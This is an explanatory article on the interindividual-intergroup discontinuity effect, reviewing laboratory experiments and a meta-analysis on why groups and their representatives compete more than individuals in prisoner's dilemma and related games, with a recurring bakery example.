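# Why groups and their representatives compete more than individuals

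## The effect and the game used to measure it

The interindividual-intergroup discontinuity effect, or discontinuity effect, is the tendency of groups to deal with each other more competitively than individuals do. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly with laboratory games that students play for small sums of money, and economists have since run similar games with teams. The effect is relevant to deciding who should bargain for a firm, a family or a country, and the same question now arises for AI agents that act for a group instead of a single user.

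Two bakers on one street agree to stay shut on Sundays. Each would earn more by opening while the other stays shut, but if both open, they split about the same business as before and lose their day of rest. Now suppose that a family of three runs each bakery and splits the takings equally, and that each person still stands to gain or lose exactly what the lone baker did. If the discontinuity effect holds here, the families will open on Sundays more often than the lone bakers would, despite having the same individual incentives.

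The psychologists Chester Insko and John Schopler built the research programme at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In one of its early papers, *Competition and cooperation between groups and between individuals*, McCallum, Harring and colleagues (1985) set pairs against pairs and individuals against individuals for ten rounds, and found the pairs more competitive. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals. The effect appears in more than one kind of task. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, cite a negotiation over several issues and an experiment in which the sides traded folded origami.

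### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments use a mixed-motive game, in which the sides' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The game is usually the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides choose at the same time whether to cooperate or compete. A side always gets more by competing, but both sides get more if both cooperate than if both compete. The payoffs below, in points, come from an experiment on repeated play in Cooper and Kagel (2023), *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Each cell gives your own side's payoff first.

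| | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| Your side cooperates | 105, 105 | 5, 175 |
| Your side competes | 175, 5 | 75, 75 |

If the other side cooperates, you earn 105 points by cooperating and 175 by competing. If it competes, you earn 5 by cooperating and 75 by competing. Competing earns you 70 points more in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating.

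The same switch takes 100 points from the other side, which drops from 105 to 5 if it cooperated and from 175 to 75 if it competed. Because the side that switches gains only 70, each decision to compete lowers joint earnings by 30, from 210 when both cooperate to 180 when one competes and 150 when both do. If both sides make the dominant choice, each earns 75 instead of the 105 it would have earned had both cooperated.

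The sides also cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. A side that alternates between 175 and 5 averages 90 a round, while steady cooperation earns it 105. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists this among the conditions that make a two-choice game a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must also pay better than mutual competition and better than being exploited.

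This reasoning applies to a single round. Over many rounds against the same opponent, a side may benefit from cooperating, because competing now can make the other side less willing to cooperate later. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation earn 1,050 points, compared with 750 for ten rounds of mutual competition. Most of the experiments use repeated rounds, so a group that competes in them hasn't simply understood the game better.

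Two quite different considerations can lead a side to compete, and each corresponds to a gap in the table. Greed means competing in order to gain from the other side's cooperation. Its size is what a lone competitor gets minus what mutual cooperation pays: 175 − 105 = 70. Fear means competing in order to avoid exploitation, and its size is what mutual competition pays minus what a lone cooperator gets: 75 − 5 = 70. How much each gap matters to a player depends on what the player expects. If *p* is the probability that the other side will cooperate, the expected gain from competing in one round is

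*p* × greed + (1 − *p*) × fear.

A player who is sure the other side will cooperate has only greed as a reason to compete, and one who is sure of betrayal has only fear. Both gaps are 70 in this table, so competing gains a player 70 whatever the player believes, and an observer can't tell from the choice to compete which motive was at work.

Other games separate the motive to exploit a cooperator from the motive to protect oneself. If the 175 in the table were 95, the game would be a Stag Hunt. Nobody could gain by exploiting a cooperator, but a player who feared that the other would compete might still compete for safety. In Chicken, a side gains by exploiting a cooperator but does better to cooperate if it expects its opponent to compete.

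The gaps describe only money, so evidence is needed to show that people respond to them. *Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001) found that payoff values linked to fear and greed were important predictors of what people chose in four one-round games. But fear and greed do not cover every reason for competing, because some people want to finish ahead of the other side, whatever they earn themselves. The 1985 experiments by McCallum and colleagues included a second game in which the competitive choice lowered the opponent's earnings and left the chooser's own unchanged. Neither greed nor fear, as the table defines them, gives any reason to pick it. Groups still competed more than individuals did, and the researchers attributed much of the effect to a stronger desire in groups to win, or to avoid losing.

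### A laboratory session

*Are Japanese Groups More Competitive than Japanese Individuals?*, by Takemura and Yuki, reports a replication at Hokkaido University that follows the procedure Insko's team set out in 1990. It describes in detail the kind of experiment behind the claim that groups compete more. The 160 students arrived one at a time, carried numbered cards instead of using their names, and drew slips of paper that assigned them to one of two sides. Each room held three people in the group sessions and one in the individual sessions. After instructions, a quiz on the rules and a practice round, the students played ten rounds for real money.

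1. Each side turned over a sheet with the payoffs for that round and had 20 seconds to think. Members of a group could talk among themselves.
2. The sides met for 15 seconds at a table outside the rooms. Lone players came in person, while a group sent one member, whom it could change from round to round. They could discuss any combination of choices, but the experimenter had told them that nothing they said was binding.
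3. Everyone went back to their rooms and had 20 seconds to write down a choice. The three members of a group had to agree on it, and in no case did a group fail to.
4. The experimenter collected the decisions, told both sides what they had earned and handed out a new sheet.

The experimenters never used the words "cooperation", "competition" or "team". They also let participants believe there would be more than ten rounds, so that nobody could treat the tenth as a last chance to betray.

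For a fair comparison, a person in a group and a person alone must play for the same amount. Otherwise groups might compete more only because more money is at stake. Takemura and Yuki divided every payoff by three for the individuals. Two cooperating groups earned 369 yen each, or 123 yen per member, and two cooperating individuals also earned 123 yen each. Cooper and Kagel addressed the same problem by paying each member of a team the team's full earnings.

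Individuals in Hokkaido made the competitive choice 26 per cent of the time and groups 50 per cent. In the American study that served as the model, the figures were 5 and 51 per cent. The difference ranged from 19 to 47 percentage points in the eleven other American comparisons in Takemura and Yuki's table. Japanese groups competed about as much as American groups usually do, but the gap was smaller because Japanese individuals competed more than American ones. Takemura and Yuki tentatively attribute this to lower trust in strangers. They could not test the difference between the countries statistically because most of the earlier papers did not report the figures they needed.

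The scoring can also count cooperation as competition. Players sometimes wrongly believe that both sides will earn the most by taking turns at the high payoff. If they agree to do this and keep to it, half their choices are scored as competitive. This happened only once in the Hokkaido study, among the individuals, and counting it as cooperation did not change the result.

### What counts as a group

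In that procedure the person at the table only talks, and the choice belongs to the three members jointly. Other experiments also report on "groups" but leave the choice to someone else. At least four arrangements go under the name:

- a group that decides by consensus, as in Hokkaido;
- a member who decides alone, while the members pool their earnings;
- an accountable representative, who decides for the whole group and expects to have to answer to it;
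- a representative who decides for the group and need not answer to anyone.

These four differ in whether people talk first, whether they must agree, and whether anyone will later ask them to explain themselves. Any of these differences might produce competition, and sharing money, which all four involve, might have very little effect by itself.

Insko, Hoyle and colleagues (1988), in *Individual-group discontinuity*, added the features of a group step by step to find out which ones affected cooperation. In the first version, three people sat in separate rooms, each played a different opponent, and they shared their earnings. In the second, the three sat together in silence. In the third, they had to discuss their separate choices, and in the fourth, they had to reach consensus on those choices. In the fifth, all three dealt collectively with all three opponents. Cooperation was lower in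 the last two versions than in the first three. These results suggest that neither sharing earnings nor talking makes people behave like a group unless they also have to agree.

In a 2015 experiment by Wildschut and colleagues, 236 women each sat in a separate cubicle and played one round against the person opposite. Those in the group sessions understood that three of them would share their earnings, but they never conferred or had to agree. Some participants expected to meet the other people on their side afterwards to discuss what each had chosen, while others expected to leave separately and stay anonymous. Group members who expected the discussion competed at a rate of 50 per cent, and those who expected anonymity at 26 per cent. Among individuals, the rates were 14 and 17 per cent respectively, and the difference between anonymous group members and anonymous individuals was not statistically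 reliable. So expecting to answer to one's side raised competition among group members even without a consensus rule. This is hard to reconcile with the 1988 result, because people who had to discuss their choices face to face presumably felt answerable too. The two designs differ in too many ways, including one round against ten, to tell which feature accounts for the discrepancy.

Accountability also seems to matter when one person decides for the whole group. In *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, Pinter, Insko and colleagues (2007) found that leaders who had to answer to their group competed more than individuals did. Leaders who were unaccountable and prone to guilt did not differ significantly from individuals. Cooper and Kagel tested something close to the unaccountable case in their repeated game, where one person chose for two and a "silent partner" shared the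 result and watched but could not communicate. In the first round of the first match, both sides cooperated in 25 per cent of these pairings, 26 per cent of pairings between individuals, and 16 per cent of pairings between two-person teams that talked and decided jointly.

It would therefore be a mistake to apply a result about committees to a representative, or to assume that representatives behave the same way whether or not they must explain their decisions to the group. In the bakery, it may matter a good deal whether the family votes on Sunday opening or lets the eldest daughter decide and never asks her about it.

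The standard comparison sets groups against groups and individuals against individuals, so it cannot separate the effect of being a group from the effect of facing one. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* reports an experiment that separated the two. Competition was lowest between individuals, highest between groups, and in between when a group faced an individual. In these mixed pairings, the group's choices did not differ significantly from the individual's. Some of the apparent competitiveness of groups is therefore a reaction to facing a group.

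### How it differs from ingroup favouritism

Ingroup favouritism is the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders. Researchers measure it by comparing how people treat the two, for instance when they divide money between a fellow member and someone from another group. The discontinuity effect is measured by comparing how two groups play against each other with how two individuals do. In Hokkaido, every opponent was a stranger from the other side. A family of bakers could be generous to one another and still treat a rival bakery no worse than a lone baker would, which would be favouritism without a discontinuity effect.

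Favouritism may still be one of the causes. Wildschut and colleagues argue that dealings between individuals evoke norms of fairness and reciprocity, while dealings between groups evoke an ingroup-favouring norm, the perceived duty to benefit one's own group even at outsiders' expense. If favouritism were the main cause, the effect might be larger in societies known for strong group loyalty. Takemura and Yuki tested this in Japan and found an effect no larger than the American ones. This is only weak evidence against favouritism as the main cause, because they also cite research that casts doubt on whether the Japanese are more group-minded than Americans.

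Researchers disagree about whether a group label alone makes people more competitive. *Individual-Group Discontinuity from the Differing Perspectives of Campbell's Realistic Group Conflict Theory* (Insko, Schopler and colleagues, 1992) reports two experiments that added a third choice to the game to distinguish trying to earn more from trying to get further ahead of the other side. It concludes that sorting people into categories does not by itself make them pursue relative advantage, which appeared only after some experience of competition. *Social categorization and group-motivated interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (Böhm, Rothermund and Kirchkamp), by contrast, reports that making people conscious of membership in a minimal group, one that exists only because an experimenter created it, was enough to increase competition in a prisoner's dilemma. The two findings may be compatible,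 because pursuing relative advantage in the three-choice game meant giving up some of one's own earnings. A label could make people greedier or more wary without making them willing to earn less to get further ahead.

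## The 2003 review of 130 comparisons

It is often hard to say why two experiments on groups disagree, because they differ in several features at once. In a meta-analysis, researchers pool many experiments and look for patterns across them. Wildschut and colleagues did this in 2003 for 130 comparisons of groups with individuals in mixed-motive situations. Groups generally competed more, and the researchers identified four conditions that make the difference larger or smaller.

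The review's 130 comparisons came from 48 experiments, according to Wildschut and Insko (2025) in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*. One experiment can supply several comparisons, for example one for men and another for women. Comparisons from the same experiment share a laboratory, a procedure and a pool of students, so the 130 are weaker evidence than 130 separate experiments would be.

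### How large the effect is

Experiments differ in their payoffs and scoring, so a meta-analyst first has to put their results on a common scale. The usual scale is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within each condition. In Takemura and Yuki's Hokkaido experiment, groups competed 24 percentage points more often than individuals, and the standard deviation was about 26 points, so the effect was roughly 0.9. Psychologists conventionally call any effect above 0.8 large.

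Across the twelve American comparisons that Takemura and Yuki list, individuals chose the competitive option 15 per cent of the time on average, and groups 51 per cent. The average gap is 36 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 11 across comparisons. If the bakers behaved like these students, a lone baker would open on about 8 Sundays a year and a family on about 26.

The average over all 130 comparisons may well be smaller than this. Insko and his colleagues ran all the experiments behind these twelve comparisons, and their usual procedure let the two sides talk and made each group decide jointly. According to the review, both features are associated with a larger effect.

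### Four conditions that change its size

The reviewers derived their four conditions from the idea that fear and greed are stronger between groups than between individuals. Each condition predicted the size of the effect even after controlling for the other three.

The size of the effect depended partly on how the opponent behaved. In some experiments the opponent is another participant who chooses freely, while in others the experimenter dictates the opponent's moves. The effect was larger when the opponent chose freely or followed a cooperative script, and smaller when the opponent reciprocated. Reciprocal scripts are typically some version of tit-for-tat, in which the opponent cooperates first and then copies the other side's previous move.

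The payoffs in Cooper and Kagel's table suggest why this matters. Over ten rounds against a constant cooperator, a side earns 1,750 points if it always competes and 1,050 if it always cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, a side that always competes earns 175 points in the first round and 75 in each of the other nine. Its total is 850, which is 200 points less than it would earn by always cooperating. Groups seem to respond to this difference. Lodewijkx, Rabbie and Visser (2006) proposed a "cautious reciprocation model", which treats group members as more rational and instrumental than individuals and specifies conditions that shrink or remove the effect by making groups more cooperative.

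The effect was also larger when group members made one decision together than when each decided separately. This agrees with the 1988 experiment by Insko and colleagues, in which cooperation fell once members had to reach consensus. But a joint decision need not involve discussion. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group*, the only difference between a group and three separate people was a binding majority vote. Wildschut and Insko told students at the University of Southampton that they belonged to a group of about ten whose majority would decide. The students never communicated with one another and the experimenter never counted the votes, but group members still competed more than individuals.

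The effect was also larger when participants could communicate freely. This third condition is more surprising, since conversation might be expected to bring groups closer together. Talking may reduce competition more between individuals than between groups, because people find a stranger's promise easier to believe than a rival group's. The available figures fit this explanation. In Wildschut and Insko's ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which allowed no communication, 43 per cent of individuals and 69 per cent of group members competed. The American averages, which come mostly from experiments with talking, are 15 and 51 per cent, which is 28 points lower for individuals but only 18 points lower for groups. This comparison can only illustrate the point, because it is between different experiments, one with a single round and the others mostly with ten.

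Finally, the effect was larger when the conflict of interest was severe. One way to measure conflict is the correlation between the two sides' payoffs across the four cells of the table. It is −1 when every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, and +1 when the sides always gain and lose together. The correlation is −0.94 in Cooper and Kagel's table and −0.80 in the Hokkaido table, so both games are closer to pure conflict than the term "mixed-motive" might suggest.

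*When groups are more competitive than individuals* (Schopler, Insko and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment that varied the degree of conflict directly. Groups competed more as the sides' outcomes diverged, but individuals did not. The increase was steeper for groups of women than for groups of men. The experiment is stronger evidence than the review alone, because the review's 48 experiments were not randomly assigned to mild or severe conflict. Laboratories that favour severe conflict may also recruit different students or explain the game differently, and adjusting statistically for the other three conditions does not remove such differences.

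### Away from the payoff table

A payoff table might itself encourage people to treat the other side as an opponent in a game. Schopler and colleagues therefore had participants make and exchange origami. The exchange rules created the same kind of temptation as a prisoner's dilemma, but participants faced it as a trading problem. The size of the effect did not differ significantly from that in a condition with only a table. This makes it less likely that the table produces the effect, although the origami task was still a laboratory exercise with rules that the experimenters chose.

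Pemberton, Insko and Schopler (1996), in *Memory for and experience of differential competitive behavior of individuals and groups*, examined whether people expect groups to be competitive because they have experienced this in everyday life. In two studies, participants remembered past interactions between groups as more competitive than those between individuals. Quarrels between groups might simply be easier to recall, so in two further studies participants kept records as they went along, for seven days in the first of them. The difference appeared again, both in how competitive participants rated their interactions and in how many cooperative and competitive ones they recorded.

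The diaries are good evidence that people experience relations between groups as more competitive than relations between individuals, but much weaker evidence that being in a group makes people compete. Nobody randomly assigned the diarists to meet others alone or in groups, and people probably meet groups in different circumstances, such as team sports, where competing is the point. The diarists also rated their own dealings, and someone who expects groups to be hostile may see more hostility in dealings with them.

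Unlike the diaries, the Hokkaido experiment used random assignment. Groups competed more than individuals in all ten rounds, and the gap did not change significantly over the rounds. Takemura and Yuki mention an earlier comparison of American and Dutch students that found no difference between the two countries. Japan is the more demanding test because the Netherlands resembles the United States in its individualism. However, the Hokkaido study is a single experiment with 44 pairs of opponents, only nine of them female.

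The standard game gives both sides equal power, which real opponents rarely have. In *The Generality of the Individual-Group Discontinuity Effect*, Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1991) tested an extreme case in which only the stronger side could affect the other's payoff. By competing, it raised its own payoff by 9 and lowered the weaker side's by 30. Groups in the stronger position still competed more than individuals did. The researchers did not analyse the weaker side's choices. Wildschut and Insko set out to do so more than thirty years later.

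### Where the effect disappears

If the correlation between the sides' payoffs is exactly −1, neither side can gain by cooperating, so individuals should compete as hard as groups. If it is +1, as in bargaining where both sides want the same outcome, neither individuals nor groups should compete, because they would gain nothing by it. Groups should therefore compete more than individuals only between these extremes. Within that range, the difference grows with the conflict of interest, but it must shrink again at some point before the conflict becomes total.

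A study by Loschelder and Trötschel, which Wildschut and colleagues cite in their 2015 paper, seems to contradict this. It found a discontinuity effect in a zero-sum negotiation over several issues, possibly because such negotiations are seldom completely zero-sum. Two sides dividing a fixed amount each want a larger share, but they may both lose if they fail to agree. If that was true here, the negotiators had a common interest in reaching a deal, and groups could put it at risk by conceding less.

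In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008) compared the prisoner's dilemma with three games in which the sides' interests agree more: Chicken, Battle of the Sexes and Leader. In Battle of the Sexes, the sides want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so, like a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Leader resembles two drivers meeting at a junction. Both do better if one goes first, and the one who goes first does best.

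Groups were significantly more competitive than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken. In the other two games, taking turns at the better outcome earned the most, and both groups and individuals did so. The participants still saw themselves as two groups, so awareness of a rival group is not enough to make groups more competitive than individuals, at least when taking turns earns the most. This limits Böhm and colleagues' finding that a group label can be enough, since they used games in which the sides' interests clashed.

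In a second experiment, Wolf and colleagues compared two versions of Chicken and found that the effect vanished when mutual competition paid very little. They likened this to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers will not attack each other if both would be ruined. The correlation measure is broadly consistent with this finding, since the two sides' interests align more when mutual competition would be disastrous for both. If the 75 points for mutual competition in Cooper and Kagel's table became −100, the game would be a form of Chicken and the correlation would rise from −0.94 to +0.33. At −200, it would be +0.64.

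Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, found almost no difference between groups facing groups and individuals facing individuals in a game where nobody could profit by attacking. Each of the 399 Japanese students started with 500 yen. Whichever side pressed an attack button first paid 100 yen per person, and its opponents lost 400 yen per person. If neither side pressed, everyone kept the full amount, so the only selfish reason to attack was the expectation of being attacked. About 40 per cent of individuals facing individuals attacked, and groups of three facing other groups attacked at almost the same rate. With 50 observations in each condition, the study would very probably have detected a gap as large as those usually found in American studies. Unexpectedly, groups that faced a lone individual attacked about twice as often.

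Mifune and colleagues suggest that the effect may be absent from games with more than one equilibrium, meaning more than one pair of choices from which neither side would gain by switching alone. As support, they say that the 2008 experiments by Wolf and colleagues found an effect only in the prisoner's dilemma. But Wolf and colleagues also report one in Chicken, which has two such equilibria. A better explanation may be that groups are no more competitive than individuals when exploitation gains them nothing or when a fight would be ruinous.

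The size of the group appears to matter much less than the payoffs. In *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, McGlynn and Harding (2009) had 487 student volunteers play ten rounds, either one against one or one against a group of two to eight. Two individuals cooperated more than an individual and a group did, but the number of people in the group made no difference. The psychologists concluded that cooperation drops when one person becomes two, rather than declining gradually as the group grows. If so, a married couple who run a bakery would be as hard to deal with as a family of eight. The experiment did not set groups against groups, so it leaves open whether two groups of eight compete harder with each other than two pairs do.

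### How robust the finding is

Wildschut and Insko, two of the main investigators of the effect, call it "a highly robust phenomenon" in games between equally powerful sides. The 2003 review includes many experiments run by the same team that wrote it, and the database Grantome lists the diary and origami studies under the same research grant. A team can repeat habits for decades, such as how it explains the game to participants, without knowing that they affect the result.

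Researchers elsewhere have found the effect too, including Takemura and Yuki, who thank Insko for his advice on planning their experiment and interpreting its results. Wildschut and Insko also cite several studies of the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other side refuses. Bornstein and Yaniv, and Robert and Carnevale, found that groups making the proposal demanded a larger share than individuals did. Luhan, Kocher and Sutter found the same in the dictator game, where the other side cannot refuse, although Wildschut and Insko cite a study of that game by Cason and Mui as a contrast.

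Böhm (2010) ran four experiments in Germany for his thesis, *When does the sheep become a wolf?*, and found that groups competed more than individuals in both an ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma. But he disagreed with Insko's team about the cause. Making people conscious of their group identity was enough to produce the effect, while making them share their earnings was not. His last experiment suggested that discussion within a group could itself create this sense of identity. If so, the effect that earlier researchers attributed to a group's common stake may have come from group identity.

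Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students, so they varied little in age and education, and most faced strangers. The sex ratio varied more, with 324 women among Wildschut and Insko's 398 participants and 134 men among the 160 in Hokkaido. Three undergraduates who met a few minutes ago may behave differently from a company board that has dealt with the same supplier for ten years. Takemura and Yuki ask whether their result would hold among friends, or among group members who had time to get to know one another first.

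Participants also usually played only one match, meaning a series of rounds against the same opponent, so they couldn't learn from a bad match and start again with a new opponent. Cooper and Kagel gave their players that chance, and teams ended up more cooperative than individuals.

Publication bias is harder to assess. Journals are more likely to accept an experiment that finds a difference than one that does not, so the published average may be too high. Small experiments are especially prone to this, and those in this field tend to be small. Only one of the 48 experiments in the review had more participants than Wildschut and Insko's 398. Group experiments also need many people for each observation. In Hokkaido, six students were needed to produce a single result for two groups. In 2025 Wildschut and Insko still relied on the 2003 review as the field's meta-analysis, which suggests that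 nobody has pooled the experiments of the following two decades.

Their own experiment is therefore a useful check, although they did not publicly fix their analysis in advance, as preregistration was not yet common in social psychology. Across all versions of the game, 63 per cent of individuals and 74 per cent of group members competed. This gap of 11 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way, is less than a third of the American average. But the review gives reason to expect a small gap here, because the students could not talk to anyone, so the result does not show that the earlier figures were inflated.

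The breakdown by power gives more reason for caution. When the two sides had equal power, group members competed 26 points more often than individuals. In the four conditions with unequal power, the gap averaged only 7 points, and in three of them it was 3 points or less. Wildschut and Insko conclude that the effect did not depend significantly on power, and acknowledge that their experiment could have missed a small difference. The gap under unequal power may have been small partly because powerful individuals already competed so often, in one condition 84 per cent of the time, that groups could hardly exceed them. Still, the average gap of 7 points has a margin of error of about 10, so there may have been no effect between unequal sides, although the 1991 experiment did find one in groups that talked face to face.

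## Experiments that separate fear from greed

A family that opens its bakery on a Sunday may be acting from greed or from fear. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma cannot distinguish these motives because both lead to the same choice. Adding a third choice can help if that choice protects a side from exploitation without letting that side exploit anyone.

Suppose either bakery can ask the council to ban Sunday opening on the street. The council charges both bakeries for this, so they do slightly worse than if they had kept their agreement, but neither can cheat any more. The table below adds this choice, labelled "withdraw", to Cooper and Kagel's payoffs. The 90 points are invented, but any number between 75 and 105 would rank the choices in the same order.

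| | Other side cooperates | Other side competes | Other side withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your side cooperates | 105, 105 | 5, 175 | 90, 90 |
| Your side competes | 175, 5 | 75, 75 | 90, 90 |
| Your side withdraws | 90, 90 | 90, 90 | 90, 90 |

If the other side competes, you earn 90 by withdrawing, 75 by competing and 5 by cooperating, so fear is now a reason to withdraw rather than compete. If it cooperates, you earn 175 by competing, 105 by cooperating and 90 by withdrawing, so greed is the reason to compete. A side that trusts its opponent and does not want to exploit it will cooperate.

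Most players are less certain than this. Let *p* be the probability that the other side cooperates, given that it does not withdraw. (If it withdraws, both sides get 90 whatever you do.) Competing earns 75 + 100*p* on average, which is more than the 90 from withdrawing once *p* exceeds 0.15. A player who cares only about points will therefore withdraw only when almost sure that the other side will compete. A player who refuses to exploit anyone has to choose between cooperating and withdrawing. Cooperating earns 5 + 100*p* on average, which is more than 90 only if *p* exceeds 0.85.

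A competitive choice in this game is therefore fairly good evidence against fear as the motive. Withdrawal is weaker evidence against greed, because a greedy player who expects betrayal will also withdraw. The game also can't separate greed from the wish to finish ahead. Unless the other side withdraws, competing leaves a side either level or 170 points in front, so it suits both motives. The 1992 experiments by Insko and colleagues used a different third choice to separate these two motives.

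### When sides can withdraw safely

In 1990, Insko, Schopler and three colleagues attributed the discontinuity effect to fear and greed. Mifune and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people choose defensively against groups. In *Individual-Group Discontinuity: Further Evidence for Mediation by Fear and Greed* (1993), Schopler, Insko and colleagues gave participants a single safe option. If fear alone explained the effect, groups should have taken that option and competed no more than individuals. Groups still competed significantly more, although the difference was smaller.

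The researchers call the remaining effect "descriptively" smaller, meaning that it was smaller on average but a statistical test has not confirmed the difference. The experiment therefore gives weaker evidence that fear makes groups compete than that something else does. Greed may not explain all of the remaining effect, since some groups may have wanted to win.

Two further experiments in the same paper used the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The researchers trained role-players to consistently recommend either cooperation or competition, and told the groups after each round what the other side had done. The results fitted the idea that group members encourage one another to pursue immediate self-interest when their opponent is vulnerable. Fear is an unlikely motive in that case, because a vulnerable opponent poses little threat.

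### Why trust can invite exploitation

The three-choice table suggests that whether trust makes groups compete less depends on what they want. If a side's estimate of the chance that its opponent will cooperate rises from 10 to 90 per cent, it will stop withdrawing. A side that refuses to exploit anyone will cooperate, but a side that cares only about points will compete, which now earns it 165 points on average instead of 90.

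In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization*, Insko, Kirchner and colleagues (2005) call this the paradox of expected cooperation. They tested it in two experiments with a three-choice version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the first, they varied how trustworthy the opponent seemed. Both groups and individuals cooperated more with a trustworthy opponent, but neither competed significantly more or less often, so presumably they mainly chose the third option less. The researchers suggest that participants may have thought it unfair to compete with someone trustworthy.

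The second experiment varied whether the two sides belonged to the same category. When they did, individuals cooperated more but did not compete more, while groups both cooperated more and competed more. Some groups may have taken the shared category as a reason to cooperate, while others may have seen a chance to exploit an opponent who was likely to cooperate. This pattern fits the paradox, but the first experiment did not produce it. The results may have differed because cheating an honest opponent feels worse than cheating one who merely belongs to the same category, even if both seem likely to cooperate.

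Same-category groups competed more than same-category individuals, and the difference was larger among participants prone to guilt. This makes sense if people would feel guilty about letting down their own side, but it would be strange if the extra competition were simple selfishness.

Unequal power may produce a similar combination of trust and exploitation. Wildschut and Insko cite an experiment by du Plessis and colleagues in which powerful individuals reported more trust than weak ones but tended to compete more. In Wildschut and Insko's own experiment, powerful players competed 80 per cent of the time and weak players 65 per cent. The powerful players were no less distrustful than the weak ones, but they cared more about winning.

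Lodewijkx and colleagues based their cautious reciprocation model partly on the goal/expectation theory of the psychologists Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel. In that theory, a side cooperates when it wants mutual cooperation and expects the other side to cooperate. Trust provides only the expectation. If a bakery family wants the Sunday customers to itself, assuring it that the neighbours will stay shut may encourage it to open.

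### Acting as a group and facing one

Researchers can also vary separately whether each side is a group or an individual. Mifune and colleagues reason that belonging to a group should increase greed, because members feel anonymous, support one another's self-interest and feel a duty to the group. Facing a group should increase fear, because people expect groups to be aggressive. If this is right, a group that faces an individual should be greedier than usual, and an individual who faces a group should be more afraid.

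*Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* tested all four pairings in a prisoner's dilemma. Every participant belonged to a set of three people who believed they were playing another set of three. A set became a group when it had to decide by majority vote, and this rule applied to both sets, to neither, or to only one. Because every set had three people, the number of opponents cannot explain the results.

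Mifune and colleagues used the same pairings, with real groups of three and real lone individuals, in their preemptive strike game, where greed gives no reason to attack. The attack rates in the table follow from their reported test statistics.

| Pairing | Motive that should be stronger | Competition in the prisoner's dilemma | Attacks in the preemptive strike game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual facing individual | Neither | Lowest | 42% |
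| Individual facing group | Fear | In between | 34% |
| Group facing individual | Greed | In between | 72% |
| Group facing group | Both | Highest | 44% |

The prisoner's dilemma results look like good evidence for both motives, because groups facing individuals and individuals facing groups did not differ significantly in how much they competed. The groups should have competed more if only acting as a group mattered, and the individuals should have competed more if only facing a group mattered.

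But the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that acting as a group and facing one each have little effect without the other. Let *a* be the extra competition from acting as a group, *f* the extra from facing one, and *x* any further amount that appears only when a group faces a group. Competition then exceeds the one-on-one level by *a* when a group faces an individual, by *f* when an individual faces a group, and by *a* + *f* + *x* when two groups meet. The researchers compared one-on-one play with the other three pairings combined, the two mixed pairings with each other, and group-on-group play with the mixed pairings combined. All three comparisons could have come out as they did if *a* and *f* were both close to zero and *x* was large. However, an individual and a group cooperated less than two individuals did in McGlynn and Harding's experiment, which suggests that *a* and *f*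 are not both zero.

The results of the preemptive strike game are harder to reconcile with the idea that facing a group increases fear. Fear seems to drive attacks in this game. In an earlier experiment by Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, nearly half the participants attacked when their opponent could strike them, but only one in 26 did when the opponent had no attack button. If people are more afraid of groups, lone individuals should attack groups more often than other individuals. In the later experiment, they attacked groups slightly less often, 34 per cent of the time compared with 42 per cent for individuals. The margin of error on this difference is about 19 percentage points either way, so a modest increase in fear is still possible.

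Groups that faced a lone individual attacked most. Mifune and colleagues offer two explanations. A defeated group of three lost 1,200 yen in total and a defeated individual only 400, so the groups may have felt more threatened. Or they may have expected the individual to be frightened and to strike first. In both explanations, acting as a group can increase fear, while the reasoning behind the experiment connected it only with greed. Facing a group may also increase greed, because a person may feel less guilt about exploiting a group than about exploiting one identifiable person. The four pairings are good evidence that both sides of an encounter matter in the prisoner's dilemma, but much weaker evidence about which motive each side contributes.

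### Where distrust of groups might come from

The safe-option experiments do not explain why anyone would fear a group more than an individual. One explanation is that people learn this fear from experience. Someone who has seen groups compete expects the next group to do the same, and so competes with it in self-defence. The members of that group then come to expect competition from other groups. On this account, fear of groups can sustain itself even if nobody sets out to exploit anyone.

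The memory and diary studies by Pemberton and colleagues support the first step of this account, that people have experiences from which they could learn distrust. They do not show that these experiences cause the distrust, or that distrust causes the competition in laboratory games.

Van Lange and Bergmann (2026), in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, set out a broader theory based on decades of research on cooperation. They argue that two individuals find it easier to cooperate than two groups do, for three reasons:

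- Reciprocity: individuals more readily return each other's cooperation.
- Empathy: they more readily take account of how the other person feels.
- Psychological safety: they feel more able to take a risk on the other person without being hurt for it.

Between groups, by contrast, people often start with an intuitive mistrust of outsiders, which leads them to favour their own side. When the other group does the same, the mistrust becomes distrust based on evidence. If one group's gain is the other's loss and people feel threatened, relations can turn hostile and even hateful. Van Lange and Bergmann thus treat bad experiences of groups as confirming an intuition people already had, whereas the learned-distrust account starts with those experiences.

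Both accounts imply that groups should expect worse of their opponents than individuals do. Wildschut and Insko measured this by having students rate the other side before making their choices. The students used nine seven-point scales, such as honest to dishonest, with higher scores meaning more negative expectations. Group members averaged 3.56 and individuals 3.31. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and both averages are on the favourable side of the midpoint.

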